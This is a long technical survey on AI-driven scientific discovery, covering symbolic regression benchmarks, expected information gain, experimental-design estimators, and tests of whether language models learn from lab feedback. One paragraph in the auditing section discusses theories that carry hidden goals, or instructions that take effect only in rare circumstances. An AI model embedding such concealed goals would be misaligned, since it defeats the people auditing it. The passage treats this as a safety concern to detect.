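SRBench is the standard benchmark for symbolic regression. The first version compared 14 algorithms on hundreds of datasets, according to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), and *Call for Action* (2025) describes an update that compares nearly twice as many algorithms. Neither version is a good test of whether a language model can discover a law, because many of the problems with known answers come from physics textbooks, and the latest version ranks algorithms by how well they predict, as *ERBench* (2026) points out.

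When Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on textbook formulas in *LLM-SRBench*, its error fell sharply within the first few attempts, which suggested that it had memorised them. To guard against this, they built their benchmark in two parts. The first has 111 problems, each made by solving a textbook equation for a different variable. They removed any problem that a language model could answer without the data. The other 128 problems combine familiar terms with invented ones, and two experts checked that the resulting equations were plausible. The table shows the best score on each part in 2025.

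| Problems | Right form of equation | Within 10% at every test point |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranged textbook equations | 31.5% | 50.5% |
| Invented terms: chemistry | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Invented terms: biology | 25.3% | 58.3% |
| Invented terms: physics | 9.9% | 36.4% |
| Invented terms: materials science | 28.1% | 88.3% |

The systems often fitted the data closely with the wrong equation. This matters for predictions outside the range of the data. Every system made larger errors there, and the systems that found the right equation more often also predicted better.

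More recent scores are no higher. On the problems with invented terms, *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) reports that PySR found 5.2% of the equations and the best system 12.7%. The systems with language models used Qwen and GPT-OSS, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. The paper leaves out the rearranged equations because they may still hint at equations a model saw in training. *AutoSR* (2026) found all six of the rearranged equations it selected, in 6 to 16 minutes each, but six is too few to show how it would do on all 111.

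The benchmark is also becoming less independent, since *Coupled Harness–Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) describes a system that uses problems from both parts of LLM-SRBench during development. Success on a benchmark also may not carry over to research. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* cites a comparison of 12 methods on 28 cosmology datasets, in which most of the methods performed poorly. Most automated discovery of models has so far only rediscovered existing knowledge, according to *Automating the practice of science*, which names scaling laws in plasma physics and models of human decision-making as possible exceptions.

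### Auditing a system by reading its theories

A formula makes some checks easy. Anyone can see that T = a × √a depends only on distance, so it can't give different answers for two planets at the same distance, or change its answer after a certain date. A reader can also work out what it implies for a planet that nobody has observed. Nobody can do this by looking at the 109 million parameters of the transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained.

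Bengio and colleagues extend the argument to theories with hidden goals. Instructions to pursue a goal would take extra bits, which would lower the theory's prior probability, and they would probably make it fit the data less well. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research. The argument is weakest for an instruction that takes effect only in rare circumstances, because it would barely worsen the fit. A reader could still notice such an instruction if the theory were short enough to read in full.

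But a formula can also hide a relevant variable. Kepler's law does not include the mass of the Sun, although a planet at the same distance from a heavier star would have a shorter year. In kilometres and days, the law needs a constant of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is at least a clue that something is missing. In the units used here the constant is 1, so it disappears. An auditor who knew only the formula could apply it to Jupiter's moons and get badly wrong answers.

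The variables in an equation may be opaque. "Risk = 2 × toxicity" is short, but it explains little if a neural network estimates the toxicity. In the study by Lemos and colleagues, the learned numbers could be interpreted as masses only because the researchers had built in the rule that acceleration equals force divided by mass.

Scientists can also check whether a formula follows from what they already know. *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes* describes a system that searches for formulas that both fit the data and can be derived from background axioms. This could expose formulas that fit only by chance. However, the method assumes that the axioms are complete and consistent, which may be hard to ensure at the frontier of a field.

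Even with a perfectly readable theory, part of the Scientist AI would remain unreadable. The inference machine in the 2025 design is a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues accept that its quick answers will generally remain uninterpretable and will often be more precise than its explanations. They compare it to a physicist who knows the laws of fluids but judges by intuition how water will flow. They want users to be able to ask for increasingly detailed explanations, but an explanation helps an auditor only if it matches how the network reached its answer.

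### Whether biology has short laws

Physics is the easiest case for readable theories, and most of the hoped-for benefits of scientific AI are in messier fields. Bengio and colleagues expect theories in biology to be approximate and limited in scope. Nobody has enough computing power to apply quantum physics to a whole cell, so the system would come to favor rougher biological theories that it can use. On LLM-SRBench, the tested systems lost more accuracy outside the range of the data in biology and chemistry than in physics and materials science, although the equations were similarly complex.

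Short formulas exist for some biological quantities, such as population growth. *Machine learning mathematical models for incidence estimation during pandemics* used the Bayesian machine scientist to find formulas that help estimate the number of new infections. In other cases, researchers combine a readable structure with fitted parts. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* used psychological theory to decide how the parts of a model should connect, and neural networks to learn what each part does. The resulting model is both predictive and interpretable.

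A formula is often the wrong form for a biological theory. In the example of the compound that stops a bacterium from growing, "the compound blocks an enzyme" is a short, readable theory, but it describes a mechanism and is not a formula. Bengio and colleagues propose writing such theories as networks of causes and effects, where each link involves only a few variables. A biologist could check any single link, but a model of a whole cell might need many thousands of links, and reading each one would not be enough to predict their combined effect.

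## Scoring experiments by expected information gain

Suppose a biologist has two readable theories about the compound: it blocks an enzyme, or it makes holes in the membrane. One way to choose an experiment is to score each option by its expected information gain, which is how much, on average, its outcome should reduce uncertainty about the theories. According to Loredo's *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956 for scientists whose purpose is simply to gain knowledge.

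### Deriving the score

Lindley measured uncertainty by entropy, which in bits is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the theories, and p is the probability of each. Two equally probable theories have an entropy of 1 bit. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.469 bits, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain (EIG) of a design is the entropy before the experiment minus the average entropy after it:

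EIG = H(theory) − Σ P(outcome) × H(theory | outcome)

In the earlier example, testing the strain with extra enzyme moves the probability of theory A from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. Either way, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, so the expected information gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

A single result can leave a scientist less certain. If theory A had a probability of 0.9 and the strain failed to grow, A's probability would fall to 0.5 and the entropy would rise from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. But the average information gain over all possible outcomes is never negative.

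Bayes' rule gives a second way to calculate the score. The two entropies in the formula are averages of −log₂ P(theory) and −log₂ P(theory | outcome), so the difference between them is the average of log₂ [P(theory | outcome) / P(theory)]. Bayes' rule says that:

P(theory | outcome) / P(theory) = P(outcome | theory) / P(outcome)

Replacing the left-hand ratio with the right-hand one gives:

EIG = H(outcome) − Σ P(theory) × H(outcome | theory)

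This is the uncertainty about the outcome, minus the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which theory was true. The two formulas agree because both give the mutual information between theory and outcome, which is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. The second formula is often easier to use because it needs only forecasts of outcomes. The table applies it to four designs, with the two theories equally probable.

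| Design | P(growth) under A | P(growth) under B | Uncertainty about the outcome | Uncertainty if the theory were known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain with much more enzyme | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Strain with slightly more enzyme | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 bit | 0.971 bits | 0.029 bits |
| Ordinary strain, in a dish that may lack the compound | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
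| Ordinary strain, double dose | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.286 bits | 0.286 bits | 0 |

The biologist would need at least 19 runs with the slightly altered strain to learn as much as from one run with the strongly altered strain. The biologist would learn nothing about the theories from the dish that may lack the compound, even though its outcome is as hard to predict as a fair coin toss.

A program that chose the least predictable experiment would therefore rate the first three designs equally. Loredo shows that this simpler rule is correct when the noise does not depend on what the scientist is measuring. An astronomer whose telescope has the same error every night should observe a planet when its predicted position is most uncertain. The rule fails in the table because the noise differs between designs.

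The score can also show when one experiment repeats another. A second run with the strongly altered strain adds only 0.211 bits to the first, because the two results will probably agree. A laboratory that runs 100 experiments at once should therefore score the whole batch together. The 100 designs with the best individual scores might include many near-copies.

Loredo treats choosing an experiment as a decision rather than an inference, because somebody has to say what each outcome is worth. Lindley valued an outcome by the information it provides. Loredo would subtract the cost of the experiment from that information, while *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) suggests dividing the information by the cost. In all these versions, a goal-free predictor could supply every probability, and people would supply the rule that more information is better.

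### Why the score is hard to estimate

When there are too many theories to list, P(outcome) is hard to compute because it is an average over all of them. The program then has to take the logarithm of P(outcome) and average that too. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, point out that this is manageable if an experiment has only a few possible outcomes, because a program can estimate the probability of each one and reuse it. If the outcome is a microscope image, almost every simulated outcome is new and needs its own estimate.

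Nested Monte Carlo makes these estimates by brute force. The program draws a theory at random, in proportion to its probability, and simulates an outcome. It then draws more theories to estimate how probable that outcome was. It repeats this many times and averages the results.

With too few inner draws, the score is too high on average. For the strain with much more enzyme, one inner draw gives an average estimate of 1.27 bits, which is more than the total uncertainty that could be removed. Ten inner draws give an average of 0.58 bits, much closer to the correct 0.531.

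A more accurate estimate therefore needs more inner draws as well as more repetitions. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as much computing, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average, as Goda, Hironaka and Iwamoto (2019) explain in *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains*. The program may also crash if none of the inner theories makes the simulated outcome at all likely, because the computer can round the average to zero, which has no logarithm.

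The number of draws matters most when each simulation is slow. In *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound*, Tsilifis, Ghanem and Hajali (2015) wanted to choose five places to measure pollutants at a contaminated site with storage tanks. Simulating how the pollutants spread underground was too slow for the tens or hundreds of thousands of draws that nested Monte Carlo might need. They replaced the simulator with a faster approximation and maximised a lower bound on the EIG, which takes far fewer draws to estimate. The method assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

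Goda and colleagues found a way to avoid the extra computing in many cases. Their program makes many rough estimates with few inner draws, then adds a small number of corrections that use more draws. Each correction is the difference between an estimate from a full set of draws and the average of two estimates, one from each half of the set. These differences shrink quickly as the sets grow, so the program needs only a few corrections from large sets. Cutting the error tenfold then takes about 100 times as much computing, the same as for an ordinary average.

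Variational methods train a neural network to approximate the missing probability, so that the program doesn't have to estimate it from scratch for each outcome. The score is an upper bound on the true EIG if the network approximates P(outcome), and a lower bound if it approximates the posterior over theories. A program can adjust the network and the design together to raise the lower bound. How close the score gets to the true EIG depends on how well the network learns.

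Contrastive methods score an experiment by how well its simulated outcomes identify the theory that produced them. The program simulates an outcome from one theory and mixes that theory with L decoys, which are other theories drawn at random. *CO-BED* (Ivanova, Jennings and colleagues, 2023) then divides the match between the outcome and its true theory by the average match across all L + 1 theories. The score is the average logarithm of this ratio.

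This average includes the true theory, so the ratio cannot exceed L + 1, nor the score log₂(L + 1) bits. With 1,023 decoys, the ceiling is 10 bits. An experiment expected to yield 12 bits and one expected to yield 20 could then get almost the same score, and the program might choose the worse one. Raising the ceiling to 20 bits would take more than a million decoys. The ceiling matters for a theory with many unknown parameters, but not for a choice between two theories, which involves only 1 bit of uncertainty.

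### Training a network to propose experiments

Bengio and colleagues propose training a network to predict the score of any experiment from its description. They call this network an information gain estimator. The Scientist AI would generate each of its training examples in three steps:

1. An exploratory version of the current experiment generator proposes an experiment.
2. The Scientist AI draws a theory relevant to that experiment from its posterior.
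3. The Scientist AI draws an outcome, assuming that the theory is true and that someone runs the experiment.

The training program then calculates log₂ [P(outcome | theory) / P(outcome)] and trains the estimator to predict this number. Suppose the generator proposes the strain with much more enzyme and the Scientist AI draws theory A. The simulated strain grows nine times out of ten. When it grows, the number is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848, and when it doesn't, the number is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.322. Theory B gives the same two numbers with the same frequencies.

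The correct score is the EIG, which is the probability-weighted average of the two numbers, 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531. Jain and colleagues, who described an earlier version of this method, train the estimator by penalising the square of its error, and the best prediction under that penalty is the average. They add that the estimator generally won't need to see several outcomes for the same experiment, as long as it can generalise from similar experiments.

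The estimator's output is then the score for training the experiment generator, a GFlowNet. If the generator sampled exactly in proportion to the EIG, it would propose the strongly altered strain about 18 times as often as the slightly altered one and never propose the other two designs in the table.

The method depends on the accuracy of the Scientist AI, which supplies both probabilities in the ratio. The estimator adds its own errors, and training the generator on the estimator's scores can amplify them. Developers could catch some of these errors by recalculating each proposed experiment's score with a slower method.

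Bengio and colleagues want a trained generator because there are too many possible experiments to list. That is true of new molecules or multi-step laboratory procedures, but not of every problem. If a biologist wants to switch off one of 20,000 human genes, ordinary code could score and rank every option, and the pipeline would not need a trained generator.

Bengio and colleagues propose their method without reporting experimental results, but researchers have built some of the components separately. Jain and colleagues describe a GFlowNet for causal graphs that closely matches the exact posterior on problems small enough to check. The GFlowNets for molecules mainly used predicted binding to a protein as their score, not how much a test would reveal about competing theories. One later version also accounted for the model's uncertainty about each candidate, making it closer to the proposal.

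Google DeepMind's ATLAS comes closer still, going by the description in Scripps AI Enablement's *AI scientist updates* (2026). ATLAS fits several small neural networks to behavioural data as rival theories. It then adjusts an experiment's design step by step to make the networks' predictions differ as much as possible, runs the experiment and refits the networks. Unlike the proposed generator, it searches for each new experiment from scratch.

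### What the information should be about

An experiment can yield a lot of information that its users don't need. Suppose the theory of the compound includes a number for how fast it breaks down at 60°C. An experiment that measured this number precisely could earn a high score for information about the theory's parameters, but it would be of little use to a biologist who wants to predict what the compound does at body temperature. Rainforth and colleagues report a similar criticism of a common method for choosing training data in machine learning, which is that the method scores information about a model's parameters when the model's users care about its predictions.

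Many laboratories want to find the best material or molecule they can, rather than good parameters or good predictions. The standard method is Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model predicts the quality of each candidate and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A formula called an acquisition function combines the two into a score. The laboratory tests the candidate with the highest score and updates the model with the result. One common formula, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction. The table shows its scores for three invented battery materials, using a multiple of one.

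| Material | Predicted capacity | Uncertainty | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 2 | 82 |
| Y | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Z | 20 | 30 | 50 |

A chemist who wants accurate predictions for all three materials should test Z, the most uncertain. A chemist looking for the best material should test Y, which could turn out much better than X. A manufacturer that has no time for tests should use X.

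Information theory can also handle the search for the best candidate. The score can measure information about which candidate is best, or how good the best one is, instead of information about all the parameters. A test of Z would then score low, because Z is unlikely to be the best whatever its exact capacity. Ivanova and colleagues make the same point about actions already known to be poor, on which an ordinary EIG score would waste experiments. The formula for mutual information stays the same in each case, and the scientist's purpose determines what to learn about.

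In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) measured how much these purposes conflict, using 36 existing datasets on how mutations affect proteins. A program started with 96 measurements and selected 96 more in each of six rounds, while a language model adjusted the software that predicted the remaining results. When the program selected variants by upper confidence bound instead of at random, the share of the best unseen variants that it recovered rose from 0.358 to 0.406. But it ranked the full set of unseen variants less accurately, with a score based on rank correlation falling from 0.647 to 0.576.

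### Measured gains over random selection

Comparing a selection method with random choice in a real laboratory would mean paying for two sets of experiments, so researchers usually replay old experiments instead. The program chooses from a list of completed experiments and receives the results only for those it chose. Replays make fair comparisons cheap, but they leave out the failed procedures and delays of new laboratory work.

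The largest of these comparisons is *Biology-in-the-loop*, by Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) at the drug company Genentech. They collected 1,389 CRISPR screens, in which biologists alter many genes one at a time and look for "hits", the genes that affect some property of the cell. They reserved 20 of the more recent screens for the final test. In each, a method could select ten batches of 100 genes, or about 5% of the total. The table shows how many hits the methods found relative to the number expected from random selection.

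| Method | Hits relative to random selection |
|---|---|
| Two methods that fit a new model to each screen | 2.4 and 2.6 |
| Genes that were hits most often in past screens | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model | 4.8 |
| AssayFormer, a network trained on past screens | 4.8 |
| A language model for three batches, then AssayFormer | 5.7 |

The combined method found 27.7% of all hits, compared with 4.9% for random selection. Much of this large gain comes from information available before the screen began. The list of frequent past hits beat both methods that learned only from the current screen, although 99% of the hits it found were genes that cells commonly need to survive. AssayFormer also improved steadily as its training data grew from one past screen to 1,349, which suggests that data from past screens matters a great deal.

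Results from the current screen helped too. In a search for genes that control an inflammation signal, AssayFormer had tested 300 genes and found 24 hits. Its next batch of 100 genes contained 11 hits when it could use those results and 7 when the researchers withheld them.

AssayFormer chooses experiments to find hits rather than to maximise information. Its final stage of training was reinforcement learning on replayed screens, with a reward for finding hits beyond those it could have found without feedback. Testing a gene that is almost certain to be a hit would score well under this reward but reveal little. These results therefore show the benefit of selecting experiments for a desired outcome, and are weaker evidence of what a laboratory would gain from choosing the most informative ones.

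Other comparisons found no advantage over random choice. In Perturb-seq, biologists alter genes and measure how the activity of other genes changes in individual cells. *LLM-guided acquisition improves pathway-specific Perturb-seq design under experimental budgets* reports that common selection methods, including those that look for the most uncertain results, often fail to beat random selection when paired with a modern predictor. Its own method shortlists uncertain candidates, then has a language model choose among them using biological context. This gave the best predictions for all five gene pathways tested in one cell line, but for only two of four in another.

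Rainforth and colleagues warn that the score's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the model used to compute it, and that a simple rule of thumb can work better when an accurate model can't be built. A wrong model can choose experiments no better than chance would, and it can also select data that lead to false conclusions when analyzed with the same model.

### Language models given shuffled results

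A language model can choose good experiments without learning anything from them, because its training may already have taught it which genes are important. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) gave language models false feedback to separate this prior knowledge from learning. They used BioDiscoveryAgent, software that gives a language model the results so far and has it choose which genes to test next. In one version, they shuffled the results so that each gene was paired with another gene's result. A model that learned from its experiments should have found fewer hits with the shuffled results.

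Across five datasets, with 640 genes tested in each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53.1 hits when given the true results and 54.1 when given shuffled ones. Random selection would have found about 30, so the model's choices were useful, but its performance did not depend on the results. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern with two smaller open models.

They also tested classical methods, with mixed results, although they describe these methods as consistently better than the language models. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts similar results for similar genes, found 148 hits on one dataset but only between 22 and 30 on the other four, no better than chance. Another classical method did well on the dataset where the Gaussian process had found only 23. A laboratory starting a new screen would not have known in advance which method to use.

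Newer language models do learn from results. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) repeated the shuffling test with data on how switching off about 8,000 genes changes the appearance of cells. Each run tested 1,000 genes. The table gives the average number of hits for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two baselines.

| Method | Average hits |
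|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true results | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no results | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shuffled results | 18.4 |
| Gaussian process with upper confidence bound | 19.5 |
| Random selection | 11.0 |

When given the true results, the model would find one hit in a group of proteins that work together and then test the rest of the group. The software helped it somewhat by listing the most common starting letters of successful genes' names, and related genes often have similar names. The Gaussian process was also deliberately simple, as Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison probably favors the language model.

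The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gained almost nothing from feedback, finding 21.8 hits with it and 20.1 without. When a model proposed a gene that was not on the list of available genes, the software replaced it with a random one. This happened to about 45% of the genes Sonnet 4.5 proposed and 9% of those Sonnet 4.6 proposed. Wainrib and colleagues think earlier studies may have missed the ability to learn from feedback partly because weaker models could not carry out their own plans. They add that the two models differ in other ways, so better use of the list may not explain the whole improvement.

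The benefit of feedback was smaller in the Genentech comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.7 times as many hits as random selection when it saw the results of earlier batches, and 4.4 times as many when it didn't. Most of its success still came from prior knowledge. *FGSS-BO* (2026) describes a shuffling test on part of a system that optimises experiments with retinal cells. The true results led to a slightly better final outcome but slower early progress than the shuffled ones. With only six pairs of runs, both differences could be due to chance.

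Zeng and Luo found no benefit from letting a language model control protein selection. The model recovered 37.7% of the best variants, compared with 38.3% for the upper confidence bound, a one-line formula. Repeated feedback also did no better than a single initial recommendation from the model.

Gupta and colleagues recommend dividing the work, with a language model contributing background knowledge and an ordinary algorithm learning from the results. Their version had the language model name promising genes, then tested the genes most similar to those. In the Genentech comparison, it found only 2.4 times as many hits as random selection, about half as many as the best language models working alone. The top-ranked method in that comparison also divides the work, but it hands over to a network trained on more than a thousand earlier screens to use results.

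## Choosing one experiment at a time or planning a sequence

Expected information gain scores an experiment by how much its own result is expected to reveal about the theories. Some experiments reveal nothing about the theories but make a later experiment informative. For example, calibrating a scale doesn't teach a chemist any chemistry, but later measurements may be useless without it.

Greedy selection means choosing each experiment for its immediate gain alone. Lindley suggested it in the 1950s. His rule, as *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) summarises it, was to run the experiment with the greatest expected gain each time and stop after reaching a preset amount of information. Long-horizon selection, or planning, also takes into account what an experiment makes possible later. The conventional method is still greedy,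 according to *MD-BED* (2026).

### Two experiments that work only together

Suppose the biologist gives theories A and B a probability of 1/2 each and has an unlabelled tube of bacteria. The tube holds one of two strains, also with a probability of 1/2 each. One strain makes extra enzyme and survives the compound only if theory A is true. The other has a reinforced membrane and survives only if theory B is true. The biologist can choose from three experiments:

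- The calibration run sequences the bacteria's DNA, which shows which strain is in the tube.
- The growth test shows whether the bacteria in the tube survive the compound.
- The stain is a quick test that points to the right theory 75% of the time, with independent errors each time.

The calibration run alone gives 0 bits about the theory, because the strain in the tube has nothing to do with how the compound works. The growth test alone also gives 0 bits. If the bacteria survive, either theory A is true and the tube holds the first strain, or theory B is true and the tube holds the second, with equal probability. If they die, the other two combinations are equally probable. Once the calibration run has identified the strain, the growth test shows which theory is true, so the two experiments together give 1 bit.

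| First run | Gain | Best second run | Gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain | 0.189 bits | Stain again | 0.143 bits | 0.332 bits |
| Calibration run | 0 | Growth test | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Growth test | 0 | Calibration run | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Greedy selection chooses the stain both times. It would never choose the calibration run, however many runs the laboratory could do, because the other two experiments always score 0 and another stain always scores slightly more. Staining until one theory was five results ahead would take about ten runs on average and give the right answer 99.6% of the time, whereas the better plan takes two runs and is always right.

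A program can find the better plan by working backwards from the last experiment. Let V_n be the most information that n further experiments can provide on average:

V_n(belief) = max over designs of [EIG(design) + Σ P(outcome) × V_{n−1}(updated belief)]

V_0 is zero, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes. The belief has to include the probability of each strain as well as each theory. The first term is the immediate gain, and the second is the average value of the experiments that can follow. With two runs left, the stain scores 0.189 + 0.143 and the calibration run scores 0 + 1. Greedy selection drops the second term, which makes no difference when only one run is left.

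This recursion soon requires too much computation. With 100 designs and two outcomes for each, a program has to evaluate 200 branches for one run and 320 billion for five.

The decision to stop also depends on later experiments. Suppose each run costs the laboratory the equivalent of 0.2 bits of information. No single run is worth its cost, so a greedy laboratory would run no experiments, even though the two-run plan provides 1 bit at a cost of 0.4. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) proves that, for any fixed way of choosing experiments, a laboratory should stop when the value of stopping now is at least the expected value of continuing. Training a program to choose both experiments and stopping times is hard because the program can get stuck on stopping too early.

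### When greedy selection is nearly optimal

Greedy selection works well when experiments have diminishing returns, meaning that doing other experiments first never makes an experiment more valuable. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. If it holds, and adding an experiment never lowers the total value, then k experiments chosen greedily have at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the value of the best k.

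To prove this, suppose the best k experiments are worth 1 bit together. With diminishing returns, at least one of them is worth at least 1/k of a bit by itself, so the first greedy choice gains at least that much. By the same argument, each later choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to 1 bit. After k choices the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of a bit, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

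This result covers experiments chosen in advance. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended it to experiments chosen one at a time in light of earlier results. Their condition, adaptive submodularity, requires that the expected value of an experiment never rises as results come in, whatever those results are. The greedy policy then achieves at least 63% of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of experiments. If it runs twice as many experiments as the best policy, it achieves at least 86% of that policy's expected value.

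Information gain does not always meet these conditions. In the tube example, the calibration run raises the value of the growth test from 0 to 1 bit, and greedy selection gets only 33% of the best total. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) also uses exclusive-or as its counterexample, and proves that information gain has diminishing returns if the results are independent of one another once the theory is known. Repeated stains are independent in this way, but the growth test and calibration run are not, because a biologist who knew the theory could still use one result to predict the other.

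Independent results are enough when experiments are chosen in advance, but they don't guarantee adaptive submodularity, because a surprising result can make the next experiment more valuable. If theory A has a probability of 0.9, testing the strain with much more enzyme is worth 0.211 bits. If another experiment first lowers that probability to 0.5, the same test is worth 0.531 bits.

Guarantees for greedy information gain therefore need further conditions. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) identifies noisy problems in which greedy selection is provably close to optimal. The guarantee depends on how well different outcomes can be told apart despite the noise. When outcomes are too hard to distinguish, greedy selection can fail to find informative tests.

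### Changing the score instead of planning

The biologist could also fix the problem in the tube example by counting information about the strain as well as the theory. The calibration run and growth test would then score 1 bit each, and greedy selection would choose both. But counting information about everything can lead to wasting experiments on details.

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives examples of both failures. In one, there are n equally probable possibilities, and each test checks one of them. All but one of the possibilities belong to the same theory, so a single test of the odd one out would settle which theory is true. A greedy rule that counts information about every possibility scores all the tests equally, so with 1,000 possibilities it could take 500 tests on average.

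Their other example is a larger version of the tube problem. It has 1,024 theories, each labelled with a ten-digit binary number. One test reveals a key, and ten others each reveal one digit combined with the key. Other, slower tests each check a single theory. A scientist who learns the key can identify the theory in 11 tests. A scientist who greedily picks each test by how much it alone would reveal about the theory scores the key and digit tests at zero, and so checks theories one at a time, which takes about 512 tests on average.

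Golovin and colleagues' solution, called EC², is still greedy but uses a different score. It considers every pair of possibilities that belong to different theories and scores a test by how many pairs it is expected to break, giving more weight to probable pairs. A pair is broken when at least one of its members is ruled out. Learning the key rules out half of the possibilities and breaks about three-quarters of the pairs, so it scores well even though no theory becomes more or less probable. EC² would also need 11 tests here.

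In simulations, Golovin and colleagues used a faster approximation of EC² to identify which of four economic theories described a person's choices between gambles. It clearly beat information gain when the theories had fixed parameters, but information gain did slightly better when the parameters were uncertain. They then used their method to choose 30 questions for each of 11 people, but compared it with the alternatives only in simulation. So information gain can do well on a realistic problem even though it can fail badly in a constructed example.

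### Deep Adaptive Design

A program can avoid computing the recursion by training a neural network to choose experiments. The network is a *policy*, a rule that takes the experiments and results so far and returns the next experiment. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Design*, train one as follows:

1. The program draws a theory from the prior.
2. The network chooses an experiment, and the program simulates its result as if the theory were true. They repeat this until the budget runs out.
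3. The program scores the whole sequence by how well it identifies the theory among decoys, using the contrastive method described earlier.
4. The program adjusts the network to raise this score.

The score estimates the total information from the sequence. This equals the sum of the expected gains from all the steps, because the uncertainty after one experiment is the uncertainty before the next, and these intermediate terms cancel:

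total information = H(theory at the start) − average H(theory at the end)

An experiment that provides no information itself can therefore improve the score by making later experiments more useful. The network also learns in advance how to respond to many possible results, so it can choose quickly during the real experiment.

Foster and colleagues compared their policy with methods that choose each experiment greedily. The table gives the total information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Each range gives a lower and an upper bound.

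| Simulated task | Experiments | Greedy method | Deep Adaptive Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating two hidden signal sources | 30 | 8.78–9.06 | 10.93–12.38 |
| Measuring how a person values delayed payments | 20 | 4.45–4.54 | 5.02–5.12 |
| Estimating how fast an infection spreads | 4 | 2.08 | 2.11 |

The policy gained at least 20% more information on the first task and about 10% more on the second. The difference on the third was within the margin of error. Excluding training time, the policy made all 30 choices for the first task in about 0.05 seconds, compared with about two and a half hours for the greedy method.

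Planning may explain only part of these gains. The greedy methods have to approximate the posterior after every result, and a poor approximation leads to poor choices. On the first task, the greedy method did no better than a list of 30 measurements fixed in advance, at 8.84 to 8.91 nats. This suggests that approximation errors made its choices much worse. Foster and colleagues say their policy likely succeeds both because it plans ahead and because it avoids these errors.

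They also ran a smaller test in which they could compute the greedy choice exactly. A single source lies somewhere on a line, most probably near 0, and the program can take two measurements. Greedy selection measures first at 0, while the trained policy starts at about −0.4 and then searches to the right. The policy's first measurement is worse on its own, but its two measurements gained more information in total, so planning does help here. Cutting a line into three equal pieces is a similar problem. The best single cut is in the middle, but making it first rules out the best two cuts, at one-third and two-thirds.

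### Newer policies and reinforcement learning

The original version of Deep Adaptive Design could not handle the tube example because it requires designs that vary continuously, such as a dose or a position, while the biologist chooses from a list. It also requires results that are independent of each other once the quantities being estimated are known. The biologist could meet this condition by including the strain among those quantities, but the score would then reward information about the strain for its own sake.

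Later work removes some of these limits. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) separates the parameters a scientist wants to know from the other unknowns and trains the policy only on information about those parameters. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) trains a policy on total information for screening experiments, which look for the few factors that matter among many.

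Other researchers train policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which lead to more reward. Here the actions are experiments and the reward is the information gained. The program can learn from the rewards alone, so it can choose designs from a list. Rainforth and colleagues trace the idea of a design policy to work by Huan and Marzouk in 2016, which already drew on reinforcement learning. That policy used a description of the posterior to choose each experiment, so a laboratory still had to update the posterior after each result. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) says that reinforcement learning methods from 2022 and 2024 perform strongly.

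*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) compares greedy selection with an exhaustive search over action sequences in four small environments. Exhaustive search succeeded in all four and greedy selection in two. The paper computes these results exactly, so approximation errors can't explain the difference, which makes it a cleaner test of planning. In one failure, the program had to pull two levers of a simulated slot machine in the right order, and neither pull was informative alone. In the other, a maze, every first move had the same score, so success depended on the order in which the program listed the moves. Four environments are too few to show how common such problems are, and exhaustive search is practical only for short sequences.

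### Searching for drugs and materials

Many laboratories want to find as many useful molecules or materials as possible with a limited number of tests. Researchers call this problem active search. The recursion is the same as before, except that the number of hits replaces the information gain. Greedy selection always tests the candidate most likely to be a hit, so it can keep testing a small group of good candidates and never find a larger group.

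Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, avoid most of the recursion with a simplifying assumption. Their method, efficient nonmyopic search (ENS), scores each candidate as if the laboratory would choose all its remaining tests at once after seeing the next result. The best choice would then be the candidates with the highest probabilities, which are easy to find:

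score = P(hit) + Σ P(result) × (sum of the highest probabilities after that result)

The number of probabilities in the last sum equals the number of tests that would remain.

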